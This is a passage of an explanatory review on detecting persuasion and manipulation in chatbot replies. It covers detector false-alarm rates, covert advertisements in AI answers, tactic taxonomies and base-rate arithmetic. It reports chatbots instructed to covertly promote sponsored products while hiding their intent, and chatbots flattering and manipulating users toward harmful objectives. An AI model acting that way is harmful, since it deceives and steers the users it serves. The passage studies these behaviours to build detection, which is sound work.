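Gemini lost less F1 on toned-down news partly because it flagged so many texts. It caught an estimated 71% of the toned-down texts but also flagged 46% of the non-persuasive ones, twice GPT-4.1 Mini's rate. All the detectors were instructed to answer "no" if unsure. More lenient instructions might help GPT-4.1 Mini catch more toned-down persuasion, but with more false alarms.

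It is also unclear how much persuasion was left to detect in the toned-down versions. Annotators checked 400 of the English texts and found that about 98% both contained persuasion and followed the instructions for their version. But nobody measured whether the toned-down versions still changed readers' minds.

### Persuasion or AI style?

In Persuaficial's tests of AI-written persuasion, a language model wrote every persuasive text and people wrote every non-persuasive one, so the results mix the effect of persuasion with the effect of AI style. A detector may flag the AI texts for their style if models tend to write emphatically, or miss the persuasion in them if models tend to sound measured.

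AI-written persuasive texts differ in style from human ones in many ways that a detector could react to. Modzelewski and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell GPT-4.1 Mini's persuasive texts from human ones using features such as vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure. The best classifier was right 76% of the time for paraphrases, 87% for toned-down versions and 98% for new texts. AI-written texts generally repeated fewer words. The toned-down ones used "might" more often, and the intensified ones used more comparatives and superlatives.

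The ChangeMyView results suggest that writing style affects detection. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged persuasion in 58% of the toned-down AI rewrites of persuasive comments, but in 80% of the human comments labelled non-persuasive. Having the same models rewrite the non-persuasive comments would show how much of this difference comes from AI style alone.

Jose and colleagues' detector flagged none of the neutral articles written by GPT-4o and only a minority of those written by Llama and Mistral, so AI style alone doesn't usually trigger it.

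*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets for a real pro-Russian influence operation. The articles were vaguer and more negative than mainstream French news, and the share of sentences with quotations was about a third as high. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups differ in both authorship and intent, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two, which is also the problem with Persuaficial.

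They did find a clue to the cause. The operators had accidentally published a model-generated checklist that marked ten instructions as followed. These included condemning President Macron and removing references to other media, which could explain some of the missing quotations. The checklist appeared in only one article, but traces of instructions appeared on 50 of the 84 sites. The persuasion was often unsubtle. For example, one article accused Macron's government of worsening a critical economic situation by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

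### Advertisements hidden in chatbot answers

Research on advertising avoids part of this problem because AI systems write the answers both with and without advertisements. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on answers from AI search services such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, after language models had inserted advertisements into some of the answers. They then had models rewrite the advertisements in the test set in new styles, either openly promotional or covert, and either emotional or based on facts about the product. The answers without advertisements stayed the same, so here too any change in the detectors' scores comes from recall.

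| Detector | Recall, original style | Recall, covert and factual, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, based on single words | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| MPNet, labels pairs of sentences | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| ModernBERT, labels each token | 0.998 | 0.989 |

Covert advertisements were significantly harder to detect than open ones in 26 of 28 comparisons. But the best detector did almost as well on covert advertisements as on open ones, and 99.5% of its flags were correct. It was trained on more than 10,000 answers containing an advertisement, and learned to mark the product, the advertiser and the rest of the advertisement separately.

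That success may not carry over to other kinds of persuasion. Even a covert advertisement in this test had to name the product, which gave the detector something definite to look for. A reply that subtly discourages a user from seeing a doctor contains nothing so definite. The detector may also have relied on signs that one model had inserted a sentence into another model's answer, and those signs would be absent if a chatbot wrote the whole reply itself.

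*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) found that small rewordings can mislead software that detects misinformation, so a text can evade classifiers without being fully rewritten.

### Can users notice?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot steers them. The researchers asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored".

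| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

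Participants who reported a bias named the books they thought the chatbot had favoured, and their detection accuracy was the share of those books that really were sponsored. Those who reported no bias scored zero. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% of participants reported a bias, compared with 22.3% when it promoted the books openly. Most of the people who noticed a bias could also name the right books, so the main difficulty was noticing it.

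Hiding the intent also made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with a chatbot that only showed sponsored books first, open promotion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, and hidden promotion raised it by 14. This effect was 60% smaller, and the gain in detection accuracy shrank by about the same proportion. Persuaficial's toned-down texts may have been less persuasive for the same reason. Hidden promotion still had a clear effect, and about 85% of the participants exposed to it reported no bias.

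The chatbots' most effective tactics may be missing from lists of persuasion techniques made for news. Salvi and colleagues found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. The models chose their tactics in response to each conversation, so this correlation doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. A flat description contains no loaded language to flag, and it looks suspicious only when compared with a warmer description of another book.

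Software could label these tactics when it had suitable definitions and the catalogue's facts about each book. Three language models labelled the descriptions, and a label counted only if all three agreed. On a sample of 75 descriptions, these labels matched human annotators' labels with an F1 of 0.90. The study didn't test whether software could use such labels to identify the conversations with hidden promotion. The labels might help, though, because even chatbots that hid their intent added caveats about other books much more often than about sponsored ones.

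A developer testing a detector on chatbot replies should include neutral, openly persuasive, and toned-down persuasive replies from the same model. The developer should report the share of replies flagged in each group instead of a single F1 score, and check whether the toned-down replies still change users' decisions.

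## What happens when technique labels are applied to chatbot replies?

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to put their savings into one company's shares and asks for its opinion. It replies, "You've clearly thought hard about this. Some people do prefer to spread their money, though that can limit what they gain." This flatters the user and mentions the safer choice only to point out a drawback. But an annotator using the 23 news labels would probably mark nothing, because the reply contains no insults, slogans or alarming words.

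Chatbot replies differ from news articles in ways that affect how technique labels apply. A reply goes to one person in private, so no rival or critic can point out what it leaves out. The chatbot can adapt it to everything the user has said. The style is usually polite and hedged, with few of the charged words that are so common in the news collections. The user has also usually asked for the reply. A columnist who urges readers to act today is using an appeal to time, but a chatbot that says "cancel it today" to a user who has lost a bank card is giving the right answer.

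Domain shift is a difference between the texts a detector was trained on and the texts it later judges. It can cause a detector trained on news to miss chatbot tactics that are rare in news and to flag ordinary help.

### Three lists of labels

Researchers who study chatbots have used other lists. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues published a list of 40 strategies, grouped into 15 families, for a study of whether persuasion could get language models to break their safety rules. Shen and colleagues later listed 17 tactics in PUPPET, a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots. The table shows roughly how the lists correspond.

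| | News list (23) | Zeng and colleagues (40) | PUPPET (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No label | Complimenting | Flattery |
| Fear | Appeal to fear or prejudice | Negative emotion appeal, threats | Fear or threat |
| Urgency | Appeal to time | Time pressure | Scarcity or fear of missing out |
| Following the crowd | Appeal to popularity | Social proof | Bandwagon |
| Shared identity | Flag-waving | Shared values | In-group appeal |
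| Charged wording | Loaded language, name calling | No close match | No close match |
| Reasons and evidence | No label | Logical appeal, evidence-based persuasion | No label |

PUPPET includes two of the devices from 1937, bandwagon and a form of transfer. It also includes tactics that only make sense when the speaker addresses one person, such as guilt, shame and gaslighting (making users doubt their own perceptions). Another is the default, where the chatbot presents one option as the usual choice so that refusing it takes more effort.

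The two newer lists differ most in that Zeng and colleagues' list includes sound reasoning and PUPPET doesn't. This makes PUPPET better suited to finding manipulation, but some of its labels still fit honest advice. Its example of an appeal to authority is a claim that leading Harvard researchers have found a certain approach most effective, and its example of framing an outcome as a gain is "You'll save a lot of money". Both statements could be true and give the user the information they need.

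### From news to tweets and speeches

Tests on tweets and speeches give an idea of how badly a detector can do on unfamiliar kinds of text. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, trained classifiers to separate propagandistic news articles from ordinary ones. A simple classifier using word counts and similar features reached an F1 of 0.93 on news.

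The team then tested the classifiers on tweets and on sentences from political speeches. The propaganda tweets came from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, and the ordinary ones were a random sample from June 2009. Among the speeches, it counted sentences by Joseph Goebbels and Donald Trump as propaganda and those by Winston Churchill and Barack Obama as ordinary text.

They also built a ranking model, which they hoped would transfer better. It learned to give the more propagandistic of two texts a higher score, rather than learning a fixed label for each text. Half the texts in each test set counted as propaganda, so readers can use the published precision and recall to calculate what share of ordinary texts each classifier flagged.

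| Test texts | Classifier | F1 | Share of propaganda flagged | Share of other texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Simple | 0.51 | 45% | 34% |
| Tweets | Ranking | 0.65 | 83% | 73% |
| Speech sentences | Simple | 0.52 | 56% | 60% |
| Speech sentences | Ranking | 0.64 | 91% | 95% |

The ranking model got its higher F1 scores by flagging most of the texts, though Wang and colleagues present the scores as evidence of better transfer. A program that flagged every text would have scored 0.67. On the speeches, both classifiers flagged Churchill and Obama slightly more often than Goebbels and Trump.

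The labels may partly explain the poor results, since many sentences in a propagandist's speech are innocuous. The classifiers were also much weaker than today's language models. Still, their score of 0.93 on news did not indicate how well they would do on other text.

Adding other kinds of text to the training data didn't solve the problem. The simple classifier scored 0.62 on a separate set of news sentences when trained only on news articles, but 0.54 when trained on articles, tweets and speeches together. *PropaInsight* (2024), by contrast, reports that models already trained on a few examples of the target text improved when they were also trained on other kinds. News collections are therefore a poor substitute for labelled chatbot replies, though they may be a useful supplement.

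### A strategy in almost every reply

A list broad enough to cover chatbot replies can have the opposite problem and flag nearly all of them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated 6,000 conversations. They took 40 popular Reddit posts about mental health, marketing, politics and everyday puzzles, and turned each into an opening question. One prompt had a language model play the user, in 15 styles such as argumentative or venting, and another had a model play the assistant. They ran this with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The assistant was told to be persuasive in one condition and only to write the next reply in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each reply with up to three of Zeng and colleagues' strategies.

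Although the chatbots were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one strategy. Logical appeal appeared in 68.9% of them and framing in 34.3%. Of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained a strategy, though comments are often short, so a labeller has less to find. In Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates, where speakers are openly trying to persuade, Piskorski and colleagues found techniques in only about half of the sentences. A label is more likely to apply somewhere in a whole reply than in a single sentence, but the gap probably exists mainly because the news-based list has no label for giving reasons.

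These labels don't necessarily mean the chatbots were being pushy. One example of a logical appeal in Gemini's instructions is an explanation of how nicotine patches ease cravings by supplying a lower dose. Anyone who asks how patches work wants an explanation like that. In conversations about mental health, the most common strategy was encouragement, which appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a strategy in a message doesn't make the message persuasive.

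Flagging nearly every reply is useless for finding the manipulative ones. If one reply in 100 is manipulative, about one flagged reply in 100 will be too, so a reviewer might as well pick replies at random. A comparison with the models that were told to persuade shows that individual strategies are more informative.

| Share of replies with the strategy | No instruction | Told to persuade |
|---|---|---|
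| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 52.7% |
| Reflective thinking | 21.3% | 3.7% |

If half of a set of replies came from models told to persuade and half from models that weren't, a reply with a logical appeal would have only a 53% chance of coming from a model told to persuade. For a reply with framing, the chance would be 61%. The clearest difference was in reflective thinking, or encouraging users to think a question through for themselves, which models told to persuade almost stopped doing. A detector that only looks for suspicious techniques would miss the loss of this helpful habit. However, the comparison concerns persuasion more than manipulation, because the instruction was to convince users that the answer was correct and didn't mention misleading them.

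The labels are only moderately reliable. Two experts labelled 53 of the replies, then met to resolve their differences. After the meeting, their agreement had a kappa of 0.847 when all decisions were pooled and 0.597 when each strategy counted equally. The lower figure suggests that they still disagreed about some of the less common strategies. Two people working independently would probably agree less.

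Gemini's labels had a precision of 58.3%, even though a label counted as correct if either expert had chosen it, so about four in ten matched neither expert. The finding that almost every reply contains some strategy is probably correct, but the percentages for individual strategies could be very inaccurate.

### Agreement on manipulative tactics

Labelling manipulation is at least as hard as labelling persuasion. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students labelled manipulation in group conversations from reality television, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.43. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to recognise but had trouble with denial and feigned innocence, probably because a reader has to know what the speaker did to tell that innocence is feigned.

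Agreement was similar on chatbot replies. Two trained annotators chose among PUPPET's tactics for 98 turns from Shen and colleagues' conversations. They picked the same label 55% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.47).

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that warns people about a chatbot's tactics during a conversation. It puts a small tag under a reply to show whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the tag highlights the relevant words and names the tactic and the incentive behind it. The team first tried to produce the tags from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.352 to 0.486. A language-model classifier agreed with them at only 0.010 to 0.106, little better than chance.

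The team abandoned the classifier and took the tags from the chatbot. Before writing each reply, the chatbot had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and DISARM displayed that choice. With the tags, participants' beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points towards the chatbot's harmful objective on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points without them, a 78% reduction. The result shows how much good warnings could help, but not that any detector can produce them. A company that wants to hide its chatbot's manipulation is unlikely to disclose the tactics and incentives the chatbot chooses.

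It is also unclear how well the tags matched what users read. A chatbot can plan to use guilt and then write a reply that wouldn't make anyone feel guilty. In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, none rejected a tag outright, and several said the tags matched what they had already sensed. But seeing the word "emotional" under a reply may well make a reader find it emotional. Every participant in the main experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results don't show how false warnings would affect people getting honest advice.

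Broader labels can work better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 3,563 conversations in which an adviser, usually a language model, argued for the right or wrong answer to questions about science, logic and probability. Two of them labelled a sample with 50 strategies, and the team then dropped the unreliable ones and merged others into 14 categories. On 140 conversations, kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 for 13 of the categories, with a median of 0.62.

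Those figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the team used the same conversations to decide which strategies to keep, and the two highest values belong to categories that only record whether the user opened with a question or a statement. Among the adviser's own strategies, agreement was highest on false statements, at 0.76. The questions all had correct answers, so the raters could check the claims. Only the misleading statements category fell below the range, at 0.36. It covers true but irrelevant facts and important omissions, much like card stacking, which the news lists left out.

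GPT-5.5 then labelled all the conversations, and on the sample it agreed with the two raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Smith and colleagues' classifier did far worse, but Jones and colleagues used broader categories and labelled whole conversations, which give a model many more chances to find a strategy than single replies do. So the two results don't show whether a newer model could name the tactic in each reply reliably enough for live warnings.

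### When manipulation is rare

A detector that does well in tests can still give mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a detector catches 80% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The table compares its results on a balanced test set with its results in ordinary use, where one reply in 100 is manipulative.

| | Balanced test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies | 5,000 | 100 |
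| Honest replies | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Correct flags | 4,000 | 80 |
| False flags | 500 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 7.5% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.14 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. Only the base rate has changed, which is the share of replies that really are manipulative. With a base rate *b*, a recall *R* and a false alarm rate *f*, the precision is

*bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

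For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. The true base rate for chatbots is uncertain. It depends on what counts as manipulation, and it would be much higher for a chatbot secretly instructed to sell something than for an ordinary assistant.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a chatbot gives ten honest replies and each has an independent 10% chance of being falsely flagged, the user has a 65% chance of seeing at least one warning. People who see warnings in most conversations will probably learn to ignore them.

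Real false alarm rates can be much higher than 10%. *MentalManip* (2024) tested models on film dialogues labelled for manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of the 899 non-manipulative dialogues (35%), and two versions of Llama 2 flagged nearly all of them. GPT-4 tended to mistake swearing and general hostility for manipulation. If 1% of chatbot replies were manipulative, a detector with a 35% false alarm rate would be right less than 3% of the time when it flagged a reply, even if it caught every manipulative one.

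Published scores can hide this weakness. *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, working from instructions alone, had a precision of 0.74, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.74 on the same collection. Together, these figures imply that about 69% of the test dialogues were manipulative, and that GPT-4o also flagged roughly 72% of the non-manipulative ones. These models are more than two years old, and chatbots swear less than film characters, so a current model might raise far fewer false alarms on chatbot replies. Anyone who uses one needs to measure its false alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

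### Can the words alone show manipulation?

Technique labels can help people decide where to look. In the example above, the detector flags 1,070 replies, including 80 of the 100 manipulative ones. A reviewer who reads only the flagged replies will find a manipulative one about every 13 replies, compared with one in 100 when reading at random. A false flag takes up about a minute of the reviewer's time, and the reviewer can check the rest of the conversation before deciding anything.

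Labels can also help users put a vague impression into words. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees had sensed that the chatbot was pushing, without knowing how, and said the tags made it more apparent. Even a label that doesn't prove manipulation can help in this way by drawing attention to a phrase that the user can then judge.

Some labels may identify tactics that work. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, flattery was the strategy most consistently associated with success. When the adviser's first message flattered the user, the odds of persuading the user were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the user had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause, but the association is still a reason to include flattery in a list of techniques for chatbots.

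The main objection is that manipulation depends on hidden aims and on effects, which may not show in the words. Shen and colleagues list hiddenness as their first criterion. Suppose a lonely user reads, "I'm here whenever you want to talk." The sentence may be kind, or it may come from a chatbot whose operator wants to keep people online for as long as possible. Even a perfect classifier that saw only this sentence would have to give it the same label in both cases.

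The evidence on effects also supports the objection. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with a chatbot and measured their beliefs before and after. GPT-4o then scored each conversation using prompts from existing research on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine measures did not correlate significantly with how far people's beliefs moved (correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

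A defender of labels can fairly reply that a detector of manipulation doesn't have to predict whether the manipulation will succeed. A con artist whose victim sees through the trick has still tried to trick someone. Shen and colleagues accept this and say that finding deceptive language is worthwhile in itself, but they object to treating a count of tactics as a measure of influence.

The conversations do contain some information about influence. When the team asked language models to predict each person's final belief, the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But the models had two advantages over the detectors. They were given the person's initial rating, and someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can hardly move up. They were also asked about the specific belief, while the detectors looked for signs of manipulation in general. Some of the correlation may therefore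 come from what the user said and believed at the start rather than from anything the chatbot did.

Readers can sometimes detect hidden aims too, if they see the whole conversation. Shen and colleagues' annotators agreed more when rating how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive across each of 17 conversations (alpha 0.80) than when naming the tactic in a single turn (0.47). A chatbot that mentions paid apps once may just be answering the question, but one that returns to them five times is probably promoting them. However, the sample is very small, and the annotators, unlike most users, were looking for hidden incentives.

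Checking facts can reveal more than labelling rhetoric. In a study by Jones and colleagues, 94% of conversations contained false claims when language models argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7% when they argued for the right one. Differences in style were much smaller. Fact-checking worked because every question had a correct answer, which is rarely true when someone asks a chatbot whether to change jobs or leave a partner. It also required knowledge from outside the conversation, which the rules for labelling news forbid annotators to use.
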